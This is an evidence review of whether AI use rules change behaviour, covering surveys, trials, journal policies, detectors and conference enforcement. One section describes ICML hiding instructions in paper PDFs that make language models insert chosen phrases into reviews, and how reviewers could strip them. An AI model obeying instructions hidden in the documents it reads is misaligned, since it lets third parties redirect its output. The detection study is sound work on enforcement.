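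The Norwegian figures probably overstate how much a new ban would reduce AI use, because they compare a ban with explicit permission, and most employers that introduce a ban had no rule before. Most of these students took the survey before their school had an AI policy, and 75.7 per cent of the men and 60.7 per cent of the women reported using AI at least occasionally. Those percentages come from a different question, but they suggest that having no rule leads to less use than permission does, particularly among women. Carvajal and colleagues suspect that some students assume AI is not allowed when there is no rule.

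A later survey, *Generative AI in Higher Education* by Contractor and Reyes (2026), found that Middlebury students rated themselves 39 percentage points less likely to use AI under an explicit ban than under unrestricted use. This was not an experiment, and because the researchers asked students about different policies, the students could see which difference was being studied and may have exaggerated it. Nearly a fifth also said the AI rules in their actual courses were unclear, and unclear rules are unlikely to have the same effect as an explicit ban.

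### From reading a rule to practising it

Most staff encounter an AI use policy as a document to read, and an experiment from before ChatGPT tested whether reading such a document changes professional decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas about matters such as collecting user data or taking code home. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company. The researchers told half of them that its culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing, and showed them a short version of the code.

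The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions for either students or professionals. The result held when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page describing the company.

These results don't show that codes do nothing. In the dilemma about taking code home, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office instead, which left the code almost no room to improve their answers. On user data, 29 per cent of the people who saw the code chose the first of the two options, against 41 per cent of those who didn't. That difference would matter if it were real, but the study was too small to confirm it, and one such gap among 11 questions could easily be chance. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a general appeal. McNamara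 and colleagues measured only what people said they would do.

One side result is more encouraging. Nineteen of the students recognised the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, in one of the dilemmas. None of those 19 said they would write such software, while some of the others said they would (p = 0.013). Knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, so the students who knew about it may already have been more careful. Still, it might help for an AI policy to describe a real leak or false citation next to the clause meant to prevent it.

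Making people practise a rule has larger effects than text alone, at least on whether they can follow it. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of teaching a policy that many universities give students, to use AI "for learning, not solutions". They randomly assigned all 1,024 students in a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga in autumn 2025, and analysed the 431 who completed every stage. They scored how well students wrote a prompt asking a chatbot to tutor them, for example by stating their level and telling it not to reveal the answer.

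| Form of instruction | Median time | Immediate gain in score | Gain six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points |
| Comics with example prompts | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points |
| Choosing the parts of a good prompt | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points |
| Choosing and writing them, with feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points |

Three minutes of examples initially produced most of the gain that 37 minutes did, but less of it lasted. The two-sentence reminder mainly improved the two parts of a prompt that its wording implied, so people who read a short rule may learn little beyond what it mentions. Even the small gain from the reminder is uncertain. Students took the first test seven weeks before the lesson and might have improved a little anyway, and there was no group without instruction for comparison.

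Of the five links, this trial covers whether people know a rule and can follow it. It doesn't show that they do follow it, because the students wrote the scored prompts for a test. The students who got only the reminder later reported using AI as a tutor at least as often as the others. Final exam scores did not differ significantly between the groups, ranging from 67 to 71 per cent. Xiao and colleagues can rule out a large effect on exam results but not a small one.

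In a much larger trial, conducted during people's daily work, the effect almost disappeared. Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months in 2023, the employer sent its staff ten different imitations of phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Anyone who clicked saw a training page in four randomly assigned groups and only an error message in the fifth.

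Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. How recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course made no significant difference. The choice of email mattered far more: the least effective emails fooled 1 or 2 per cent of recipients, and the most effective about 30 per cent. Without an untrained group for comparison, an employer that happened to send emails that were easier to spot later in the year would have credited the training with the improvement.

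Few people took in the training. Only those who clicked saw it, over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff formally completed fewer than a quarter. Employees who finished an interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but conscientious people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues also describe a later study by Lain and colleagues, in which trained employees did no better than those who had only received emails warning of the consequences of failing. That would fit the explanation that most of the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the lesson.

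The hospital trial tested training, and everyone in it was subject to the employer's security rules. Phishing also involves an attacker trying to deceive the employee, whereas someone who pastes a client's file into a chatbot usually does so knowingly. But the trial is the only experiment here that observed employees' real behaviour at work over months, so its tiny effect deserves more weight than larger effects measured in a single session.

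### The missing trial

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no randomised test of an employer's AI use policy, whether it measured incidents or any other outcome, though a company may have run one without publishing it. The nearest published work varies workers' access to an AI tool. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, 2025), Microsoft and 66 large firms randomly chose which of more than 7,000 workers would get Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft's software recorded how these employees worked for several months before and during the experiment.

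Dozens of firms agreed to randomize who got a new AI tool, and a hospital system randomized who got security training, so reluctance to take part is a weaker excuse for employers than for universities. A firm could also randomize who gets a policy clause on checking AI output. Because incidents are rare, it could count errors in a random sample of letters instead.

Such a trial could also show where a policy fails, by separating the effect of issuing a rule from the effect of following it. Dillon and Contractor and Reyes both use a method for this, known as instrumental variables. Suppose a rule raises the share of letters that staff check from 40 to 60 per cent, and the share of letters that go out with a wrong figure falls from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent. Issuing the rule then prevented 0.2 errors per 100 letters. But it changed what happened to only 20 letters in every 100, so the effect of checking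 on those letters is

0.2 / 0.20 = 1 error per 100 letters checked because of the rule.

The first figure shows what the document achieved. The second shows whether the check is worth enforcing. If it is near zero, the check doesn't catch errors and stricter enforcement would be pointless. The division is valid only if the rule affects errors solely through checking. If the rule also leads staff to use the AI assistant less, or to give it easier letters, some of the improvement comes from those changes, and the trial would have to record them too.

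## AI rules in scientific publishing, measured from the text

Scientific publishing comes closer than most workplaces to filling this gap. Journals and conferences publish their AI rules, and researchers can measure traces of AI use in the submitted text without asking anyone. Authors and reviewers are not employees, and most reviewers are volunteers, but like Maria at the insurance broker, they work to deadlines with a chatbot available and nobody watching.

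Journals usually set different AI rules for authors and reviewers. Most let authors use AI if they declare it. Many ban it for reviewers, the researchers who judge a paper before publication, partly because the paper is still confidential and uploading it to a chatbot can leak it.

### Estimating AI use from word counts

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citations, and 5.2 million papers published in them between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70 per cent of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy at the other 1,529.

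To estimate how much AI the authors used, they relied on the fact that language models favour certain words. Take some made-up numbers. Suppose the word "pivotal" appears once in every 1,000 sentences that people write and 11 times in every 1,000 that AI writes. If it appears 2.5 times per 1,000 sentences in one month's abstracts, and AI wrote a share α of those sentences, then

2.5 = 1 × (1 − α) + 11 × α

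and α is 0.15, or 15 per cent. He and Bu did this with all the adjectives in the abstracts at once, choosing the share that made the observed word counts most likely.

The method works only for large groups of papers, since a single author may habitually use words like "pivotal". It also can't distinguish a paper that AI wrote from one that AI polished. Formulaic technical prose can look like AI text, and so can the English of non-native speakers. Scientists who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary, which would raise the estimate even if they wrote every word themselves.

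He and Bu checked their results with three other methods. One compared word frequencies with projections from the years before ChatGPT, and its monthly estimates closely tracked theirs (a correlation of 0.98). A commercial detector, which they ran on only 30 abstracts a month, agreed less well (0.66). The steep rise since 2023 is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Growth with and without a policy

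Estimated AI use grew at similar rates in journals with and without a policy, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.72). Hardly any of the policies tried to curb AI use, though the paper's title treats this result as a failure. Nearly all the journals that require disclosure allow AI for writing and editing, so an author who has a chatbot rewrite an abstract and discloses it has followed the rule. More AI use at such a journal creates more opportunities for incidents, but it does not mean that more authors have broken the rule.

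The 27 journals that banned AI use make up less than 1 per cent of the group with a policy, so even if all their authors had stopped using AI, the group's average would barely have changed.

He and Bu also don't know when each journal adopted its policy. A journal that published its first rule in December 2024 counts as having a policy for the whole period, including the two years before ChatGPT existed. When they collected the policies again in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, about half the number that had lacked a policy in January. So they are largely comparing earlier adopters with later ones, and for much of the period many journals in both groups had no rule. Papers also take months to be published, and He and Bu accept that the effects of recent policies may not yet be visible.

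Average monthly growth in AI use, in logarithms, was 0.042 in journals with a policy and 0.059 in those without. Over two years, those rates would multiply AI use by 2.7 and 4.1 respectively, which looks like a considerable slowdown. However, each average depends only on the first and last months of the series, so one odd month at either end could produce the gap. The significance test also has little power, because it compares a few dozen monthly growth rates rather than millions of papers. The study provides no good evidence that policies slowed AI use, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

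### Who discloses

Whether authors disclose their AI use is a better test of a disclosure rule. In a full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found that 76, or about 0.1 per cent, disclosed AI use. For the first quarter of 2025, they estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

Not all of the other 39 broke a rule, because some journals have no rule and others exempt light editing. Some journals ask for the declaration in a cover letter or an online form, but He and Bu checked only the methods and acknowledgements sections. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford that publishers should drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends (*AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*).

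Even so, these exceptions are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes ten of the journals in a study described below, requires authors to declare AI use when they submit a paper. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25 per cent disclosed it, presumably a share of the authors whose text the publisher's detector flagged. That would still be much higher than one in 40, perhaps because authors must address the requirement when they submit, whereas they can overlook a paragraph in a journal's guidelines. But the two figures come from different journals and different methods.

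The disclosure rate in He and Bu's sample rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, and they suggest that policies are gradually encouraging openness. But the sample has 4,513 papers from 2025, so 0.43 per cent is at most 19 papers, and the early 2023 figure is about one paper.

Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy. Since 70 per cent of all the journals have one, this is roughly the share we would expect if the policies made no difference. This is stronger evidence against disclosure rules than the growth figures, but it assumes that about 70 per cent of the full-text papers also appeared in journals with a policy, and He and Bu don't report whether they did. International bodies on publication ethics also told authors in 2023 to declare AI use, so some authors may disclose it whether or not their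 journal has a policy.

Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, give several reasons why authors don't disclose their use of AI. Policies rarely explain how to word a disclosure or how much detail to include. Colleagues may think less of people who admit to using AI. Authors may also forget what the AI contributed. In one experiment they describe, people who had written with AI often couldn't say a week later which ideas and sentences were their own. Similarly, He and Bu suggest that authors are being cautious about their reputations. Glynn calls nondisclosure "a lie" and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest.

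If vague wording and poor memory are the main obstacles, a better form should help. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built one that takes authors through their AI use step by step and drafts the statement for them. In a test with 31 authors, statements produced with the form were more complete than those the authors wrote unaided, and on average 127 characters longer. However, the researchers had asked all 31 to write a statement, so the test can't show whether the form would persuade authors who currently say nothing to disclose their AI use.

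One journal in He and Bu's sample, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, doesn't ask authors to disclose AI use because its staff can't screen for it consistently. An employer that adds a disclosure clause to its policy has the same difficulty, and usually has less text to check the declarations against.

### A ban for reviewers at ten cancer journals

The AACR's journals banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on 29,544 sets of reviewer comments and about 46,500 abstracts from 2021 to 2024. The detector wrongly flagged only 4 of 12,908 reviewer comments and 40 of 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT.

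Detections in reviewer comments had been rising since early 2023. They fell in the quarter after the ban and then began to climb again. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments, or 4.8 per cent.

The size of the fall is unclear. Evanko and Di Natale write that detections dropped "by >50% (from 46 to 34)", but a drop from 46 to 34 is only 26 per cent. Both figures could be right if the 50 per cent refers to the share of comments flagged and the journals received about 50 per cent more comments that quarter. They don't mention such an increase, so the ">50%" may be a mistake. Even the 26 per cent fall could be due to chance, because with counts this small, two successive quarters would differ by 12 or more nearly one time in five if nothing had changed.

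If the ban did reduce AI use, the reduction was short-lived. Detections averaged 87 a quarter in 2024, almost twice the 46 before the ban. Reviewers may have followed the new rule at first, then stopped when they found that nothing happened to people who ignored it, as would be expected with a policy that nobody enforces. AI use might also have risen even faster without the ban, but there were no comparison journals to test this.

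Abstracts are a rough comparison, because authors were allowed to use AI if they declared it. In 2024 the detector flagged 23 per cent of abstracts, nearly five times the rate for reviewer comments. The ban could explain part of that difference, but reviewers and authors do different work, and reviewers may always have used AI less.

### When a detector accuses somebody

A few false positives hardly affect a trend, but they matter a great deal when an organisation punishes people based on detector results. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors on about 50,000 reviews. They started with reviews that people had written by 2017, then had language models polish them or write new ones for the same papers. The table gives the share that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labelled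 as AI-generated.

| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0% | 1% |
| Written by a person and polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written entirely by AI | 98.3% | 95.8% |

The results for human writing may be flattering, because these old reviews were public and the detectors may have trained on them.

How much the errors matter depends on the rule. Suppose a conference with 10,000 reviews allows reviewers to polish their writing with AI but bans all other AI use. Reviewers polish 6,000 reviews with AI and have AI write another 500 outright. Pangram would flag about 490 of the 500, along with 186 of the polished reviews, so more than a quarter of the flagged reviews would have followed the rule. Under a complete ban, those 186 would also be violations and no one would be falsely accused, but many other polished reviews would go undetected.

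Saha and colleagues conclude that rules allowing AI only for polishing text can't be enforced with current detectors. An employer would face the same problem if it let staff use AI to improve a client letter but not to write it. Saha and colleagues also doubt Pangram's widely reported estimate that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, because the figure probably includes reviews that people partly wrote themselves.

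ICLR chose not to punish anyone solely because a detector flagged their text. In a retrospective, ICLR (2026) explains that it ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews. When both labelled a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers alerted the senior researcher handling the paper, who could treat this as one sign of poor quality. ICLR rejected any paper confirmed to cite publications that don't exist, after at least three people had checked the references.

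An invented reference is an incident whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a search can confirm that the publication doesn't exist. The other studies count AI use or missing declarations, which may do no harm. ICLR doesn't report how many papers it rejected for invented references, so its figures can't show whether such references became rarer.

### Hidden phrases at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) enforced its rule for reviewers far more severely. Its 2026 meeting received over 24,000 papers and used more than 17,000 reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a survey beforehand, about 40 per cent of past reviewers strongly preferred a ban on AI and about 30 per cent strongly preferred allowing it. Only 74 people answered, but the organisers wrote two policies in response to the split.

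The conservative policy banned reviewers from using AI, except inadvertently in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive one let reviewers use AI to understand a paper, find related work and polish their text, but not to judge the paper. ICML put reviewers under the ban only if they had chosen it or said they would accept either policy, so those reviewers knew the rule and had agreed to it. There was some pressure to agree, because authors who wanted their own papers reviewed without AI had to be willing to review without it.

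To catch violations, ICML hid an instruction for language models in the PDF of every paper, telling them to include two particular phrases in their review. The organisers picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. If both appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a chatbot and pasted in the answer.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed the method to avoid a weakness of ordinary detectors, which repeatedly flag people who naturally write like a chatbot. With hidden phrases, a reviewer's style doesn't matter, because the organisers pick the phrases at random and an honest reviewer can match them only by chance.

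The hidden phrase has to be drawn from a set large enough that honest reviewers are unlikely to use it by chance. In one version, Rao and colleagues told the AI to begin its review with an opening drawn from 1,200 possibilities, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". Among 12,000 honest reviews, up to ten might begin with the chosen words by coincidence. ICML's list allows more than ten billion pairs of phrases, and its organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review covered by the AI ban at one in 10,000. A person also read each flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

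*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the method detected violations in 795 reviews by 506 people. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers entirely because more than half of their reviews were flagged. Each paper's authors had to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because their nominated reviewers, 398 people in total, had broken the ban.

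The count of 795 reviews is a minimum. In ICML's tests, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time, so the method would have missed some AI use. Reviewers could also delete the phrases, and the method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. It couldn't catch reviewers who asked a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses and then wrote the review in their own words. Agarwal and colleagues say it may have found only "some of the most egregious and careless uses".

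### How many reviewers broke the ban

ICML's announcement doesn't give the number of reviewers under the ban, so the share who broke it is unknown. The 795 reviews are about 1 per cent of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people under the permissive policy, whom ICML did not check for this purpose. If the ban had covered all 17,000 reviewers, the 506 caught breaking it would be 3 per cent of them. If it covered 40 per cent, the share who strongly preferred it in the survey, they would be about 7 per cent. Any undetected violators would raise either figure.

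*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a much higher figure from an anonymous survey after the reviewing, in which 22.5 per cent of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model. The crowd workers described earlier, by contrast, admitted less AI use than the researchers could detect. Anonymity may have made ICML's reviewers more honest. The survey also covered private uses, such as asking a chatbot to explain a concept, that leave no hidden phrase in a review. Only 1,486 reviewers answered across both policies, fewer than one in ten, and they may not be typical.

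Under the permissive policy, 36.5 per cent of reviewers admitted at least one forbidden use. This doesn't show that permission causes more violations than a ban, because the reviewers who strongly preferred AI were all under the permissive policy and were probably more willing to use it in forbidden ways. The permissive policy was also harder to follow, since it let reviewers ask a chatbot to clarify a passage but not to summarise the paper.

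ICML assigned the two policies at random among some of its papers and reviewers. This is the closest anyone has come to a randomised trial of a workplace AI policy. Dudík found that the policy had almost no effect on papers' scores, reviewers' confidence or which papers the conference accepted. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer.

Because some reviewers broke the ban, the groups differed less in AI use than the rules suggest. The division used earlier for checked letters corrects for this. If 60 per cent of reviewers with permission used AI, against 22.5 per cent of those under the ban, the effect of AI use itself would be the policy's effect divided by the difference, 0.375, or about 2.7 times as large. The policy's effect was almost zero, so the corrected effect is still very small. This should discourage anyone who expected the ban to prevent distorted decisions.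 The ban may still have protected confidentiality, or authors' trust that a person had read their work, but scores don't measure either.

### After the penalties

ICML announced its penalties after the reviews were in, so they could only affect later conferences. The first obvious change was among organisers, when NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its papers later in 2026 to enforce a rule against uploading them to chatbots. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, had shared the method with the NeurIPS organisers and says researchers showed "overwhelming support" for it.

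Some NeurIPS reviewers soon found the hidden text, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. The computer scientist Sören Auer noticed it after converting a PDF to Word. He assumed the authors had planted it to win a good review, and at first rejected the paper. Auer objects to "treating your reviewers as suspects". The organisers told reviewers who wrote in not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who never asked may have penalised some innocent authors.

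NeurIPS does not seem to have published a count of the reviewers it caught. A lower count than ICML's could mean that fewer reviewers were using AI or that more of them had learnt to remove the phrases. An anonymous survey with the same questions each year would be more useful, because its results wouldn't depend on whether reviewers know about the phrases.

A different rule, for authors, provides some further evidence. The 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors for the first time to write the text substantially themselves and to attest that they had done so. NeurIPS then ran the AI detector Pangram on the submissions, rejected 178 papers (18.4 per cent) and requested proof of compliance for 123 more. It rejected 22 of the 178 at a lower detector score because their authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it.

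These rejections are less certain than ICML's. Pangram classifies text in short stretches, and the result depends on their length. It flagged at least nine-tenths of the text in 42.7 per cent of the papers when the stretches were about 300 words long, but in only 12.7 per cent when they were about 100 words long, the length NeurIPS used for its decisions. Saha and colleagues think that a merely polished paper would rarely have more than half its stretches flagged, unless the author's style causes false flags throughout.

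NeurIPS also checked earlier submissions and submissions to its datasets and evaluations track, to which the position-paper rule did not apply. The table shows the share of papers with at least 90% of their text flagged, based on the longer stretches of text.

| NeurIPS track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers (new rule in 2026) | 11.9% | 42.7% |
| Datasets and evaluations | 0.8% | 9.3% |

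The two tracks started with rates of heavy AI use too far apart for a comparison to show what the new rule achieved. Heavy use rose by 31 percentage points under the rule and by 8.5 points in the other track, which makes the rule look useless. But it became 3.6 times as common under the rule and nearly 12 times as common in the other track, which makes the rule look effective. Many authors did sign the attestation and submit text that looked AI-written, even though ICML had rejected 497 papers over AI use that spring.

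## Surveys of employees and managers

Most workplaces don't publish their output, so most of the evidence on how staff respond to AI rules comes from surveys. The largest, from the University of Melbourne, included more than 32,000 workers. The university's researchers ran it independently, though it was partly funded by KPMG, which advises companies on AI.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that two in five employees said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether it did. Forty-seven per cent had some training or education in AI. Of the employees who used AI at work, 70 per cent used free public tools and 42 per cent used tools their employer provided.

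Almost half of these AI users admitted breaking policy, and the breaches include uploading company information, such as sales figures or customer data, to a public AI tool. Forty-eight per cent had done this, 14 per cent only "rarely" and 34 per cent at least sometimes. The question had no time limit, so an upload from two years earlier counts.

Fifty-seven per cent had concealed their use of AI, either by not mentioning it or by presenting AI-generated content as their own. Some of this concealment breaks no rule. An employee who sends a routine email drafted by a chatbot has arguably presented AI content as her own, but she wouldn't have to disclose it under a rule like the Energy Department's, which covers only output with legal or binding effect.

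Of the people surveyed, 63 per cent had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately, and 47 per cent said they had used it in ways that could be considered inappropriate. The gap could exist without anyone lying, because a whole team can notice one careless colleague. But Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may have under-reported their own misuse, even though the survey was anonymous.

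### Violations with and without a policy

The most useful comparison is between employees who have a policy and employees who don't. Gillespie and colleagues give the share of each group that admitted policy-breaking behaviour, including uploading company information or copyrighted material to AI tools. Employees can do this even if their employer has no AI policy. The last column is calculated from the study's figures, as explained below.

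| Employer's policy on generative AI, according to the employee | Admitted such behaviour | AI use that would explain the figure (no policy = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bans it | 67% | 2.8 |
| Guides its use | 56% | 2.0 |
| Employee unsure | 38% | 1.2 |
| None | 33% | 1 |

The figures clearly show that many people break the rules, but they are weak evidence against bans. Taken at face value, they suggest that policies are harmful and that bans are the most harmful. Gillespie and colleagues conclude more cautiously that bans may be ineffective and that having a policy doesn't guarantee compliance.

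The percentages appear to cover only employees who use AI, and a ban changes who those employees are. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees use AI and 20 of the 60 upload company data, which is 33 per cent. The company then bans AI, and the 30 most careful users stop. The same 20 people still upload data, but they are now 67 per cent of the remaining users. If instead only 15 people still used AI and 10 of them uploaded data, the figure would also be 67 per cent, although the ban would have halved the number of people uploading.

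Some employees avoid AI because of rules. Of the 27 per cent of employees who never intentionally use AI at work, 14 per cent said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed. These people, about 4 per cent of all employees, are not counted in a violation rate among AI users.

Employees who use AI more also have more chances to break a rule. If 33 per cent of people upload something at least once at a given level of use, and every use is equally risky, then at twice that level the share is

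1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.55,

or almost exactly the figure for employers with a guiding policy. The last column of the table extends this calculation to the other groups. Staff under a ban would have to use AI nearly three times as much as staff with no policy, which is hard to believe, so the loss of careful users is a likelier explanation for their high figure.

Another difficulty is that a survey may not show whether a policy came before or after an incident. Samsung banned generative AI because employees had already uploaded source code, and those employees could truthfully report in a survey that they had uploaded company data and that their employer had a ban. A policy may also teach people to recognise a violation, since someone who has never read a data rule may not think of a customer list as sensitive.

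Under-reporting probably doesn't explain the gap between employees with and without a policy. In the crowd-work experiment, a written request not to use AI generally reduced admitted use more than actual use. If employees react similarly, the true gap is larger than the table shows.

Gillespie and colleagues don't adjust these figures for country, industry or how often people use AI. A more informative survey would ask all employees the question, including those who don't use AI, limit it to the past month, and ask when the policy began. Surveying the same people before and after the policy began would be better still, provided that usage logs were available to check whether they had merely become less candid.

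Surveys from security companies are usually even weaker evidence of whether policies work. IBM's yearly breach reports cover only organisations that were breached, and IBM sells security products. Sellers of monitoring software like to publicise how many employees admit using banned tools, and high numbers help them sell the software. Without a figure for similar employees who face no ban, we can't tell whether banning the tools reduced their use.

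### Who knows the rules

In the Melbourne survey, 56 per cent of AI users said they had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Employees' opinion of their employers' support for responsible AI use, including governance, fell between 2022 and 2024 in nine of the 17 countries surveyed in both years. Finland had the largest drop, from 52 to 41 per cent. Employers were presumably writing more AI rules over this period, but employees' use of AI was growing in all 17 countries. People who use a tool every week may notice gaps in the rules that they had no reason to think about before.

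*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* reports on policy awareness in one software organisation. Between July and September 2026, an employee interviewed colleagues by video call and recorded one of three answers about the policy for 65 of them. Forty-one were not aware of any policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and 6 said they knew the policy and followed it.

People who used AI often were hardly better informed. Of the 36 most frequent users, 31 were unaware of a policy or unclear about it, compared with 28 of the other 29. That difference could easily be due to chance. Some respondents were unsure whether they could use sensitive work information with AI tools, which is probably the most important question for a data clause to answer.

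The study doesn't establish whether the organisation had a policy. If it had none, the 41 people who knew of none were right, and the failure was at the first of the five links rather than the second. None of the three possible answers fit someone who knew the policy and ignored it. Such a person would have had to answer falsely, and might not have wanted to admit a violation to a colleague even if the survey had offered that answer. The number of people who said they followed the policy, six, is therefore a poor measure of both knowledge and compliance.

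Managers can also disagree about whether a policy exists. *An investigation into the uptake, content, dissemination and impact* (Fulford and Doherty, 2002), a working paper on information security policies, cites a survey of European businesses from the previous year in which 82 per cent of business managers, but only 66 per cent of IT managers, believed that their organisation had a comprehensive security policy. The IT managers probably knew more about what the documents covered. If the same is true of AI, a survey of executives will find more policies than a survey of the people who run the approved tools, which may explain some of the difference between Littler's 68 per cent and the lower figures from employees.

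### Policies and how much people use AI

DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals, has found that organisations with an AI policy report much higher AI adoption than those without. Policies may encourage use, but heavy use may prompt employers to write policies, and enthusiastic managers may both buy the tools and publish the rules. Employees who use AI a lot are also more likely to have come across the policy, so some of the difference may reflect whether respondents know their employer has one.

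Some evidence suggests that employees often start using AI before their organisation has rules for it. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025 for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025). Eighty per cent used generative AI regularly. Many of their organisations provided access to tools, but fewer invested in training or clear policies. Where AI use came first, a later policy can't have caused the adoption, although it may have increased use afterwards.

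*Chat First, Worry Later* looks at how policies might affect people who already use ChatGPT at work. The researchers surveyed 224 such people in Europe, apparently in early 2024, about how often they used ChatGPT, for how many kinds of task, and how much they worried about companies collecting and sharing personal information.

Among the 121 participants who reported no policy, those who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less often (a standardised coefficient of −0.23) and for fewer kinds of task (−0.26). These effects are modest, with privacy concern accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how often they used it. Among the 103 participants with a policy, neither relationship was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people without rules rely on their own judgement about privacy, and that a policy makes this judgement less important.

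That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two groups barely differ. A standard test comparing the two groups' correlations gives p-values of about 0.10 for how often people used ChatGPT and 0.20 for the number of tasks, so chance could explain both differences. In addition, the "no policy" group consists of people who ticked "No restrictions", some of whom may have had a policy that permitted everything.

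If the researchers are right, worried employees hold back from using AI when there is no policy. These employees are presumably also more careful about what they paste. A policy that reassures them but has no effect on their less worried colleagues would therefore increase AI use without making any of it safer. The survey can't show whether this happens, because the researchers didn't ask what information people put into ChatGPT.

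The two groups used ChatGPT about equally often, although those with a policy used it for more kinds of task, an average of 3.3 against 2.7. This is weak evidence against the idea that heavier use explains the extra violations under guiding policies in the Melbourne survey. But the sample is small, and it excludes people who had never used ChatGPT or had stopped.

Participants with a policy also knew slightly more about how ChatGPT handles data. They judged 39 per cent of 11 statements correctly, compared with 34 per cent for those without one. Nine in ten participants overall wrongly believed that OpenAI guarantees to anonymise personal information. The most common rule, which 47 of the 103 participants with a policy reported, was that staff must anonymise data before entering it, but people who think OpenAI does this automatically have little reason to comply. Only 12 participants said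 that their employer required training or a similar measure before they could use ChatGPT.

### An older survey about security policies

None of these surveys compares incidents at organisations with and without an AI policy. Two decades earlier, *Do Information Security Policies Reduce the Incidence of Security Breaches* (Doherty and Fulford, 2005) made this comparison for information security policies, which set rules for how staff may use an organisation's computers and data. Doherty and Fulford surveyed IT managers at large British organisations and found no statistically significant relationship between having a policy and the number or severity of breaches.

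Heikkila (2009), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Information Security Policies*, repeated Doherty and Fulford's study in law firms and describes the original in detail. Doherty and Fulford surveyed British organisations with more than 250 employees, and only 7.7 per cent of those approached took part. Managers estimated how many breaches of eight types, such as viruses, hacking, theft and human error, they had experienced in the past two years, and rated the worst breach of each type on a five-point scale. Neither having a policy nor updating it more often made a significant difference for any of the eight types. Older policies were sometimes associated with less severe breaches, but Doherty and Fulford saw no strong or consistent pattern.

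In a later paper, *The Information Security Policy Unpacked*, Doherty, Anastasakis and Fulford offer one possible explanation. They suggest that the policies take too technical a view of security, concentrating on keeping data confidential, accurate and available while neglecting people and the organisation around them. They examined the published policies of 61 universities and found them highly technical, covering surprisingly few issues.

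However, they didn't test whether universities with broader policies had fewer breaches. In the original survey, breaches were not significantly less severe in organisations whose policies covered more issues. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the researchers' list of 11 issues was itself mostly technical, including encryption and virus prevention. A policy could cover all 11 and still include little about trust or the pressures that lead people to break rules.

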